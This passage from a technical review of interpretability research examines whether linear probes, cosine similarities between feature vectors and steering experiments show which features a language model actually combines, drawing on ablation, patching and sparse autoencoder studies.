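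The interaction in these models is not small. After Bürger and colleagues removed the differences between topics and averaged out variation unrelated to truth, the first two principal components explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, but only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. These components matched t_G and t_P with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an even larger interaction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Vicidomini took the differences between the activations of matched true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and computed their leading direction without using the negation labels. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the direction that reverses under negation, and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Low variance is therefore not a reliable sign that a direction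 represents an XOR.

These results don't show that the XOR of an arbitrary pair is readable, because this XOR is the truth value of the statement without "not". Marks tested about half a dozen pairs in a single model. Including the other studies, probes have been tested on fewer than ten pairs and about ten models, and truth and negation are the only pair with detailed results from several models. Lee and colleagues warn that evidence that one feature is represented linearly doesn't carry over to another, and the same caution applies to XORs.

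*PolySAE* (2026) surveys many more interactions but measures them differently. It adds terms for products of feature values to a sparse autoencoder's decoder, and these terms play the role of δ. The 10,000 most active features form about 50 million candidate pairs. The strength of the learned interaction was only weakly related to how often two features occurred together, and some rare pairs had strong interactions, such as a feature for "star" with one for coffee and tea. These strengths are fitted parameters of the autoencoder, so they don't measure how accurately a probe would read the XOR of each pair.

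### Why probes still generalise

Marks pointed out that readable XORs should make ordinary probes generalize poorly. Suppose we train a probe for A on data where B is always absent. A and A XOR B are identical on these data, so training can't distinguish them. If their directions are perpendicular and equally prominent, logistic regression gives them equal weight. On new data where B is always present, A and A XOR B are opposites, so their contributions cancel and accuracy should be 50%. Yet probes often transfer well. Marks's probe for truth worked on statements beginning with "Bob" after training only on those beginning with "Alice".

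The four points show when such transfer should work. Let g be the average effect of A over inputs with and without B. The effect is g − δ/2 when B is absent and g + δ/2 when it is present. If the probe's direction is the difference of means on the training data, it is g − δ/2, and its inner product with the effect of A in the new data is

(g − δ/2)·(g + δ/2) = |g|² − |δ|²/4

The probe therefore ranks the new examples correctly on average if |δ|/2 is smaller than |g|, and in reverse if it is larger. Marks's prediction of 50% is the case where they are equal. If the XOR direction is only half as prominent, with |δ|/2 = |g|/2, and perpendicular to g, the two effects of A have a cosine of 0.6. If δ has length 0.1 and g length 1, the cosine is 0.995. (A fixed threshold can still fail, because B also shifts the probe's reading.)

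Negation is an example of reversal. In Vicidomini's experiment, the effect of truth in affirmative statements had a cosine of −0.415 with its effect in negated ones. If the two effects are equally long, |δ|/2 is about 1.6 times |g|. A probe direction derived from affirmative statements correctly ranked 98.1% of pairs of true and false affirmative statements, but only 7.9% of pairs of negated ones. Bürger and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement solves the problem because δ cancels, so the difference of means is g. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, the general direction separated true from false statements of both kinds with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

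The usual answer to Marks's puzzle is that basic features are more prominent than most XORs, which itself needs explaining. If XORs are side effects of other computation, we would expect them to be weak. If they are useful, but less so than basic features, training may give them a smaller share of the limited total weight size. Newgas adds that a probe penalized for large weights will tend to favour a single input over XOR, which had the longer read vector in his toy network.

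Small interactions can still add up. Suppose 100 features differ between the training data and the new data, and each has an interaction with A of length 0.2·|g|, all in perpendicular directions. Their sum has length 2·|g|, which is just enough to reduce the probe to chance. With ten such features, the inner product is still 90% of |g|². This agrees with Marks's observation that probes usually get gradually worse as the new data differ more from the training data.

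The sum also suggests that varying as many features as possible in the training data could help. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which truth probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. In its own experiments, truth probes generalised much less well when a task added even a few steps of computation.

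### Readable combinations and the ones a network uses

The angle between v_A and v_B doesn't predict the direction of a new XOR. Suppose the earlier neuron for French AND dog writes its output along a vector w. This adds the term ab·w to the activation vector, and so adds w to δ. The neuron's output weights determine w, so w can point in any direction without changing the French or dog vectors. The neuron makes XOR readable if w is outside the plane of those two vectors and no other interaction cancels it, but not if w is zero.

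The number of dimensions limits which logical functions of features linear probes can read. A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate at most d + 1 points in every possible way, which is 5,121 points for the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B. Thirteen features have 8,192 combinations of values, so a linear probe cannot read every logical function of them, however the model represents them. Two features have only four combinations, so this limit does not rule out reading every function of a pair. With 10,000 features, linear probes could read the XORs of all pairs only approximately, through superposition.

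If XORs are readable for most pairs, a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses that pair. Suppose a network uses 2% of pairs, and probes succeed on all of those and on 90% of the rest. A success raises the probability that the network uses a given pair from 2% to 2.2%. If probes succeeded on 10% of the unused pairs, the probability would rise to 17%. A handful of hand-picked examples can't establish how often probes succeed on unused pairs. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to sample pairs at random and use causal interventions to find out which ones the network uses.

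## Do probes or cosines identify what a network actually combines?

To find out whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, researchers change something inside the network and measure the effect on later activations or the output. The two common methods are ablation and activation patching.

Ablation removes an internal quantity. For example, researchers subtract one feature's contribution from the activation vector, or stop an attention head from attending to a particular token. If the output changes, that is evidence that it depended on what they removed. But removal can also put the network into an unnatural state, as Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed*, and the output may change for that reason alone.

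Activation patching reduces this problem by replacing an activation instead of removing it. Researchers run the network on two inputs, a source and a donor, then run the source again with one activation replaced by its value from the donor run. If the output moves towards the donor's output, the patched activation carries information that the network uses.

Neither method measures an interaction between two features in a single step. Removing A while B is present gives f(1,1) − f(0,1). This difference is 1 whether f is A AND B or the sum a + b. If f is A OR B, the difference is 0, because B alone makes the output 1. To get the interaction term, researchers also have to measure the effect of A when B is absent, f(1,0) − f(0,0), and subtract it.

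Real networks contain cases like the OR. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output, and backup heads take over if those fail. The model's margin for the right name over the wrong one is 2.57. Removing eleven of these heads one at a time lowers the margin by amounts that add up to 0.67, while removing all eleven together lowers it by 1.30. For eleven randomly chosen heads, the two figures are about equal.

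### A formula that probes could read

Darade and Thorat trained small transformers on a task with an explicit formula. The input gives a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a position D, and the network has to output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, each with the value 15. The correct answer is therefore 15 for D = 0 and D = 1, and 0 for D = 2. In general it is

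⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B

which means dividing N by B^D, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. Three ten-layer networks with different random starting weights averaged 99.83% correct answers on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

Linear probes seemed to support the guess that the networks calculate B^D first, then the quotient N/B^D, then the remainder. The input lists N, B and D in that order, so the activations at the token for D can contain information about all three. R² is the share of the variance that a prediction explains. At the token for D, probes predicted B^D with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0, and the quotient, both before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. The final answer was most readable near the end of the network, at the output positions.

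Darade and Thorat ran two controls. A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so the activations contain information about the quotient that a linear function of the inputs doesn't provide. However, the probes also predicted the quotient fairly well in untrained networks with the same architecture. At the token for D, training closed at most 33% of the gap between the untrained R² and a perfect score. Random weights therefore accounted for much of the result, as they did in Newgas's network with a frozen first layer.

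An R² of 0.96 is also easier to reach than it sounds. When D is 0, the quotient is N itself, which can be as large as 999, but for larger D it is usually much smaller. In base 16, a rule that returns N when D is 0 and a constant otherwise would have an R² above 0.99 without any division. The probe is good evidence that the activations combine N with D in some way, but weaker evidence that they contain the result of a division.

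### What the answer positions read

Darade and Thorat next tested what the network takes from the token for D when it writes the answer. They first blocked the answer positions from attending to this token in certain layers. With layers 2 to 9 blocked, accuracy was still 91%, but blocking layer 1 as well reduced it to 35%. Attention in layer 1 reads layer 0's output, so most of the useful information leaves the token very early. That information could still be the quotient, which was already highly readable in the early layers.

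Patching gave a clearer answer. For each input that a network had answered correctly, Darade and Thorat chose three donor inputs, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. Each donor's correct answer differed from that of the original input. In every layer, they then replaced the keys and values that the answer positions read from the token for D with those from the donor.

| Donor differs in | Source's answer unchanged | Answer changes to the donor's |
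|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

If the answer positions had used the quotient from this token, a donor with a different N or B should have changed some answers, but none changed. Only the value of D mattered on this route, although probes could read much more from the same activations.

The token for D comes immediately before the answer positions, and these networks pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no other part of the input could have passed the readable quotient on to the answer. But the test counts only whole answers, so it would miss an influence too weak to change a digit.

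The networks must still combine N, B and D somewhere. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of connections between tokens that was enough for most of the task. The sets they found kept 28% of the possible connections and reached 93.4% accuracy. In these sets, N, B and D stayed mostly separate and combined only at the answer positions.

Darade and Thorat did not work out how the answer positions combine the three values, so the networks may still calculate a quotient there. Their finding concerns one localised route in small networks trained on a single task. It shows that a probe can read a plausible intermediate result at a place where the network doesn't use it, but not how often this happens in language models.

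### Probes and behaviour in language models

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and traced which sparse features contributed to each probe's score and which to the next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token always changed that token, but changed the probe's score by less than 1.

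Palit and colleagues selected the features by what they contributed to, which makes this separation less surprising. Features that contribute to a probe and not to the next token should affect the probe more. Many features also contributed to both, and removing these changed the next token in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness. The next token is also only one part of a model's behaviour, since a model may detect a toxic quotation and use that information several sentences later.

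Some directions that probes find do affect behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the general truth direction at one layer changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The study then tried to reproduce this effect by removing only 16 of an SAE's 16,384 features, using different methods to choose the 16.

| What the study removed | Statements with changed behaviour |
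|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features aligned with it and with large gradients | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with it | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

A gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Features chosen by alignment alone had about ten times the effect of random ones, so the geometry was informative. But using the gradient as well nearly doubled the effect with the same number of features. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the first-order causal effect of a direction into the three factors in its title, and only alignment compares directions.

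### Cosines and the features that a layer writes

Droste and colleagues compared decoder cosines with ablation effects on a much larger scale. Their main experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model, and three SAEs. One SAE supplied "state" features from the residual stream before a layer, another supplied "update" features from the output of that layer's MLP, and the third supplied "target" features from the residual stream after the layer. Each candidate causal relation was a triple with one feature of each kind.

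To choose candidates, they used the interaction score from the first section, which replaces interventions with averages over text, and divided it by the standard deviation of the target feature. If the state and update features occur independently with probabilities p and q, and their interaction term is I, the score before the division is

(1 − p)(1 − q)·I

For rare features this is almost equal to I, but correlations between the features can distort it badly. Suppose each feature occurs on 1% of tokens, and half the tokens with one feature also have the other. A target that is the sum of the two would then score −0.98, almost the same as the interaction term of OR.

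Droste and colleagues therefore tested the candidates with ablation. Wherever the state and update features were both active, they removed the update feature's contribution from the MLP output and measured how much the target feature changed. They counted a change of at least two standard deviations of the target as a strong effect. Of 262,735 triples in Pythia-160M, 38,125 (14.5%) had strong effects.

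For each triple, they then computed the target vector's cosine with the state vector and with the update vector. The table shows how many of the strong effects a search for high cosines would have missed. The table also includes a smaller experiment on Gemma-3-4B, a larger model from Google.

| Model | Triples tested | Strong effects | Both cosines below 0.7 | Both cosines below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
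| Pythia-160M | 262,735 | 38,125 | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30,000 | 12,139 | 53.6% | 18.9% |

High cosines still predicted strong effects in Pythia-160M. Of the triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, nearly five times the overall rate. But only 3,211 triples had cosines that high, and they accounted for 6% of all strong effects. A high cosine is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the update feature writes the target, but a low one gives little reason to think it doesn't.

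The Gemma result is weaker evidence against cosines. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores, out of 231,198, so they don't know how many strong effects exist in total. Of the strong effects they found, 68.2% were among the 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines, but only 13.8% were among the 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines, about what a random selection of that size would include.

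*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also found that similar vectors can have similar effects. It compared a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B with the most similar features in other layers. Cosines and steering effects both tended to decrease with distance from layer 28. The paper attributes this to the similar features adding the same pattern to the residual stream. This agrees with the high success rate for update-target cosines in Pythia. In both cases, however, the cosine identifies features that write nearly the same thing, not features that a later layer combines.

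### What the transition study tests

The cosines in Droste and colleagues' study compare each input with the target, not the two inputs with each other. The results are evidence against Laptev and colleagues' proposal to trace a feature's causes by looking for similar vectors, but they don't directly test whether networks tend to combine features whose vectors are close. The state and update vectors could be 10 or 90 degrees apart and still both be perpendicular to the target.

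The ablation also does not establish a joint effect, because it removes only the update feature, and only where the state feature is also active. If the target simply copied the update feature and ignored the state feature, the ablation would still have a strong effect for every state feature that often occurs with that update feature. A single dependency between an update and a target can therefore appear in many triples. The experiment lacks a comparison with the same ablation on tokens where the state feature is absent.

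The model itself only adds the state and update features at this point, because the residual stream is a running sum. If the target responds to them jointly, the nonlinear step is in the encoder of the SAE, which the researchers trained separately and is not part of the model. Later layers may or may not respond to the sum in the same way.

A smaller experiment in the same study does involve a nonlinear step, the MLP. Droste and colleagues removed the state feature and measured the change in the update feature, which the MLP outputs. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the update features depend on the state features. But the researchers didn't compare these effects with cosines, and they again removed only one feature at a time.

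The threshold for a strong effect is also less strict than it sounds. A feature that has the value 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 everywhere else has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, a change of 0.06 in this feature would count as strong. Effects of this size may be real but may have little influence on what the model does next.

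### Cosines between two inputs

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) comes closer to testing the inference from angles, because it compares pairs of input features. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but reconstructs several layers from one list of features. The study trained crosscoders with 1,536 features on a small language model that writes children's stories, and measured how strongly pairs of features interacted at the same MLP neurons. For each token and neuron, it found the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input. It then calculated every other feature's interaction with this one by multiplying the size of that other feature's contribution by the length of the neuron's output vector and dividing by a normalising constant.

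The study lists the 20 feature pairs with the strongest interactions and the 20 with the highest cosines. In a crosscoder trained to keep interactions low, the only pair on both lists is the features for the words "liked" and "loved". This pair had the strongest interaction of all and a cosine of 0.90. There are more than a million possible pairs, so two unrelated lists would almost never overlap. The overlap is therefore some evidence that features with close vectors tend to share neurons.

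The other 19 pairs with high cosines were mostly near-duplicates, such as two features for the verb "play". The strongly interacting pairs also included some with quite different meanings, such as the name "Tom" and words that conclude a story. But in an ordinary crosscoder, the seven strongest interactions all involved the same feature, for conflict and plot twists, so the measure may partly reflect how large a feature's contributions are. The study doesn't report a correlation between cosine and interaction over all pairs, which would be more informative than the two lists.

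A larger problem is that the measure counts features that meet at a neuron even if their effects simply add. Let x₁ and x₂ be the contributions of two features to a ReLU neuron with a bias of zero. Their interaction term is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

which is zero whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. The vectors for "liked" and "loved" are about 25 degrees apart. If the neuron's input weights are random, two such vectors produce contributions of opposite sign only 14% of the time, compared with 50% for perpendicular vectors. For neurons of this kind, close features would interact less than perpendicular ones, which is the reverse of what the inference from angles assumes. With a negative bias, two contributions of the same sign can interact, as in the neuron for AND. The relation between angle and interaction thus depends on the biases, even when the input weights are random.

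*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the size of the cosine between two steering vectors had almost no correlation (0.04) with the size of the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other.

### Measured interactions between features

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured joint effects directly in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and recorded a quantity at the output, such as the model's preference for a correct verb form over an incorrect one. From 384 such runs, they estimated how much of the variation came from the features' separate effects and how much from interactions. Their pairwise effect is the interaction term from the first section, averaged over the presence and absence of the other 14 features.

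Adding up the features' separate effects explained most of the variation. In the main comparison, which covered six tasks in each of three models, this sum left 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained for the median prompt. At earlier layers, where more of the network remains to process the features, the figure was 11% to 32%. In all 18 combinations of model and task, adding a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of subsets that Ma and colleagues had not used for fitting.

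A network may combine features often even if their interactions at the output are small. Some of the 16 features present at the chosen layer may themselves be the results of earlier combinations. For example, a detector for French text about dogs could combine earlier features for French and dogs and still have a perfectly additive effect on the output. The measured interactions also depend on the size of the change. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine cases, as one would expect if small changes keep most neurons in a nearly linear range.

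The amount of interaction also depends on which directions count as features. Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures of them that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The model and the original activation vector stayed the same, but the unexplained share rose in all 18 combinations, including from 2.2% to 12.0% for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B. A claim about which features a network combines therefore holds only for a particular set of features, and two SAEs trained on the same layer could support different claims.

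These experiments provide nearly everything needed to test directly whether the angle between two features predicts their interaction. The SAE's decoder gives the cosine between every two features and the fitted model gives their interaction, but Ma and colleagues did not compare the two. A comparison would also have to account for the strength of each feature, because the interaction terms measure the effect of removing whole contributions, while the cosine ignores their length.

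## What angles do predict

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, most of the change in the output was the sum of the features' separate effects. Angles predict these separate effects much better than they predict interactions. The angle between two concept vectors shows how far a change along one moves the activations along the other, and angles sometimes help researchers find directions that a model uses.

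### Side effects of moving along one direction

Let u and v be concept vectors of length 1 at an angle θ. Steering with strength α replaces the activation vector h with h + αu, so the reading along v becomes

(h + αu)·v = h·v + α·cos θ

The reading along v changes by α·cos θ, regardless of the value of h. At 60 degrees, half of the intended change also appears along v, and at 90 degrees none does.

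Once a nonlinear step acts on the reading, the side effect depends on h too. Suppose α is 1, θ is 60 degrees and a neuron computes ReLU(v·h − 1). If v·h was 2 before steering, the neuron's output rises by 0.5. If it was 0.8, the output rises by 0.3. If it was 0, the output stays at zero.

The formula also assumes that later components read along v itself. The read vector r_B from the two-feature circuits has r_B·u = 0 at every angle, so steering along u does not affect a component that reads with r_B.

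*ORBIT* (2026) reports that, at one layer, the tone vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46. If the vectors have length 1, adding both members of a pair at full strength raises the reading along each by 0.55 for the first pair and by 1.46 for the second.

An obvious remedy is to subtract from u its component along v and rescale the rest to length 1. Steering with the result leaves the reading along v unchanged but raises the reading along u by only α·sin θ. This keeps 89% of the effect when the cosine is 0.46, but only a third for warmth and empathy in Qwen3-8B, whose cosine is 0.943. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all its personality vectors perpendicular weakened steering substantially. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) recommends the remedy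 but acknowledges that some interference remains. In its example, the activations still included hardly any cases of warmth without sycophancy after this correction.

### Spillover between word meanings

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested how well cosines predict side effects for ordinary word meanings. They used two Llama models from Meta, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, and got similar results with two Qwen3 models. For each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, they built a "semantic axis" by averaging the differences between the activation vectors of ten pairs of antonyms. For comparison, they used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on the same scales.

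Words' positions along the axes correlated with human ratings on every scale, with correlations from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. The angles between axes also matched the survey. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the beautiful–ugly axis points partly in the same direction as the soft–hard axis. Kozlowski and Boutyline describe the cosine between two axes as highly predictive of the correlation between the two scales in the survey. Overall, the axes are far from perpendicular. Three directions account for more than 45% of their variance in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular axes of equal length.

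In the steering experiment, the researchers asked the model whether it associated a word such as "piano" more with "soft" or with "hard". While it processed the question, they added a vector to the activations for "piano". This vector lay along a different axis, such as beautiful–ugly, and was 0.33 times as long as the activation vector. They measured how much the probability of "soft" changed and averaged the changes over words and both directions of steering.

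This spillover was roughly proportional to the cosine between the two axes and had the same sign. It was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were also smaller, by a factor of about ten, which suggests that this model is harder to steer in general. In the smallest Qwen3 model, many spillovers looked like zero because the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The cluster at zero disappeared when spillover was measured on the scores before they were converted into probabilities.

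A spillover proportional to the cosine is what α·cos θ predicts, so it is evidence of a linear effect and not of joint computation. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered along only one axis at a time, so they could not measure an interaction term. Their averaging also hides some nonlinear effects. If f(α) is the result of steering with strength α, the average over both directions is

[f(α) − f(−α)]/2

and any part of the response proportional to α² cancels. Averaging over words conceals whether the effect of steering depends on features that the word already has.

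The result is still informative, because algebra alone doesn't guarantee it. The researchers steered at 30% or 50% of the model's depth, and the proportionality held through all the nonlinear layers after that. But the overlap between the axes may not be the only cause. Later layers could also use a piano's beauty as evidence that it is soft, even if the two axes were perpendicular. Steering with only the part of the beautiful–ugly axis that is perpendicular to soft–hard would distinguish these explanations, because any remaining spillover could not come from the overlap.

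### Where the linear prediction fails

The near-zero correlation in *How Far Can You Steer?* showed that the proportionality doesn't hold for every kind of steering. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference, were nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of 0.086, but steering one trait also changed others.

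Perpendicular vectors can have such side effects even if everything downstream is linear. Suppose a later component reads along a vector that is 45 degrees from both u and v. Adding either one at strength 1 raises the component's reading by 0.71. The formula α·cos θ gives the change along v, but a behaviour that v influences may also depend on other directions.

Steering can also fail for the trait it targets. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Joschka Braun steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. He built each vector from the differences between activations for answers that matched the trait and answers that did not. The effect varied between questions, and on some of them steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

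Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours Braun could steer reliably. One was the average cosine between the individual activation differences and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. The other was how well the vector separated the two kinds of answer, measured as the distance between their averages divided by their spread. Both measures describe how well a single direction represents one behaviour, so they don't involve the angle between two concepts. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

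*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours, but it measured separation as the difference between the averages, without dividing by the spread. Two groups can have distant averages and still overlap heavily, so this result is compatible with the earlier one.

Braun also trained vectors with seven types of prompt and compared them. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in distinctly different directions but worked about equally well. This can happen if each has a large component along the direction that later layers read, called the read vector. Two vectors 60 degrees apart can both be 30 degrees from the same read vector, and each then has 87% of the maximum effect. But their cosines with another concept's vector may be very different, so a side effect predicted from those cosines can depend on which prompts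 the researcher used.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) finds that the best local direction for a trait varies across regions of activation space, especially for behaviours such as power-seeking. In the earlier notation, the effect of A changes by δ when B is present. A direction that changes with context can therefore indicate that the model has already combined features, but a single concept vector averages out this change.

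### Weekdays and months on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) provides the best evidence that geometry can lead researchers to a mechanism. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE decoder vectors by cosine similarity and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group held the days of the week and another the months, each arranged in a circle in calendar order.

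The full set of angles between concept vectors can distinguish a circle from a tight cluster, even when a single angle fits both. If the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle, the cosines of their 66 pairs range from 0.87 for neighbours to −1 for months half a year apart. The cosine of 0.87 between January and February could also occur in a tight cluster. The circle suggests a possible algorithm, in which the network finds the month four months after January by rotating January's position by 120 degrees.

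Small transformers trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) do use circles in this way. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers, their sum has the coordinates

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x·cos y + cos x·sin y

The circles provide the sines and cosines, but the joint computation is multiplying them, which requires a later nonlinear step. The circles don't show whether that multiplication happens.

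GPT-2's vectors for the days of the week form a circle, and so do its vectors for the months. Yet it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 corresponding questions about months, which is no better than guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the circles in these two more capable models. At the token for the day or month, they moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation vector, particularly for weekdays. They also moved the activation in Mistral to points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended on the angle around the centre. The plane they had found by grouping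 SAE vectors, without using the arithmetic task, worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task at the same layer.

These interventions show that later layers read the day from its position on the circle, but not that the model adds by rotating that position. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses a different algorithm for the addition. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, then converts 14 to February.

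The evidence comes from interventions at the last token of the question, where the model combines the month with the number at layer 18. Transferring the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" to a question about months made the model answer "February". The reverse transfer, from "six months after August", made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. The activations also differed between sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. A circle of months was present at the month's own token throughout, but at the last token it appeared reliably only from layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

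Feucht and colleagues traced most of the computation at layer 18 to 28 neurons, 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 read the starting day, month or hour through one of the gated MLP's two inputs and the number to add through the other. The MLP then multiplies the two readings. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this lets the model combine information from separate subspaces, which is the opposite of what one would infer from small angles.

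Circles also appear in the addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. Someone predicting the arithmetic from the shape at the input would correctly expect position on a circle to matter, but would expect the wrong period. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may use different mechanisms.

### Does training make angles informative?

Although a network can combine features at almost any angle, training may tend to place features close together if later layers combine them. A small angle between two features would then be evidence, though not proof, that later layers combine them.

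One can state the required regularity for an MLP with a smooth nonlinear function σ. Suppose one changes h by αu, by βv, or by both, and the changes are small. The interaction term at an output is approximately

αβ · Σⱼ wⱼ·σ″ⱼ·(rⱼ·u)·(rⱼ·v)

where rⱼ and wⱼ are the read vector and output weight of neuron j, and σ″ⱼ is the curvature of σ at that neuron's current input. If the read vectors are spread evenly over all directions and wⱼ·σ″ⱼ is the same for every neuron, the sum is proportional to cos θ. Angles would then predict interactions. (The random ReLU neurons discussed earlier gave a different result because the two features were their entire input, not small changes to it.) But training can select read vectors for particular pairs, and output weights of opposite sign can cancel.

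Angles are also informative if the later layer takes dot products with the concept vectors themselves. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network of this kind to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, from a 10,000-word vocabulary. Its output for word k is ReLU(w_k·h + b_k), where w_k is also the vector that the network adds to h when word k is present. The angles and lengths therefore determine how strongly each word affects every output.

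Prieto and colleagues found that training placed the vectors of words that often occur together close to each other, so that their interference helped the reconstruction. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". This arrangement can also make an output depend on a combination of words. For example, if the names of two band members each add 0.4 to the reading for "Beatles" and the bias is −0.5, neither name alone activates the output, but together they give 0.3.

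In a language model, the MLP has separate read vectors, so co-occurrence could cause close features to be combined more often than distant ones, even if later computation had no influence on the angles. Training may place two features close together because they often occur in the same text, and a detector for their combination is also more likely to be useful if they occur together. *PERSONA* (2026) suggests that its "nervous" and "careless" vectors have a positive cosine because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

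Co-occurrence can produce elaborate shapes by itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, analysed word embeddings, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, and under some technical conditions, the inner product of two word vectors is approximately

log[P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

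where P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. For months, this quantity depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates of the months must then be sines and cosines, which puts them on closed loops, with a circle in the leading two dimensions. These embeddings have no later layers that could do calendar arithmetic, so the circle can't be a product of such arithmetic. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths in vectors for musical chords.

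Comparing pairs of features that occur together equally often would not be enough to control for co-occurrence, because the pairs may still differ in the contexts their features share. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from the statistics, the embeddings still formed the circle. Other seasonal words preserve it. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that some features instead share directions because they rarely occur together.

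The best evidence that computation can shape geometry comes from another experiment by Prieto and colleagues. They trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence carried no information about which cities were near each other. A linear probe could still recover the cities' map positions from the vectors the network learned, with an R² of 0.98 for cities the probe had not seen. Keeping only the vector directions that encode these coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%.

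The task therefore determined the geometry, which supports the view that angles carry information about later computation. But that information is about which cities are interchangeable. Two neighbouring cities have similar vectors because they lie in almost the same direction from any distant third city. Closeness doesn't identify which cities the network combines, because it has to combine every city with every other. This agrees with the high success rate of close matches in Droste and colleagues' interventions, where a small angle meant that two features wrote nearly the same thing.

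Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two origins by checking whether an arrangement matches the co-occurrence of the features. This works for cities, because the training data contain no matching co-occurrence pattern, but not for months, because co-occurrence and calendar arithmetic both predict a circle in calendar order. Pressure towards small weights wouldn't distinguish the origins either, because even a unique minimum-norm geometry need not place jointly used features close together.

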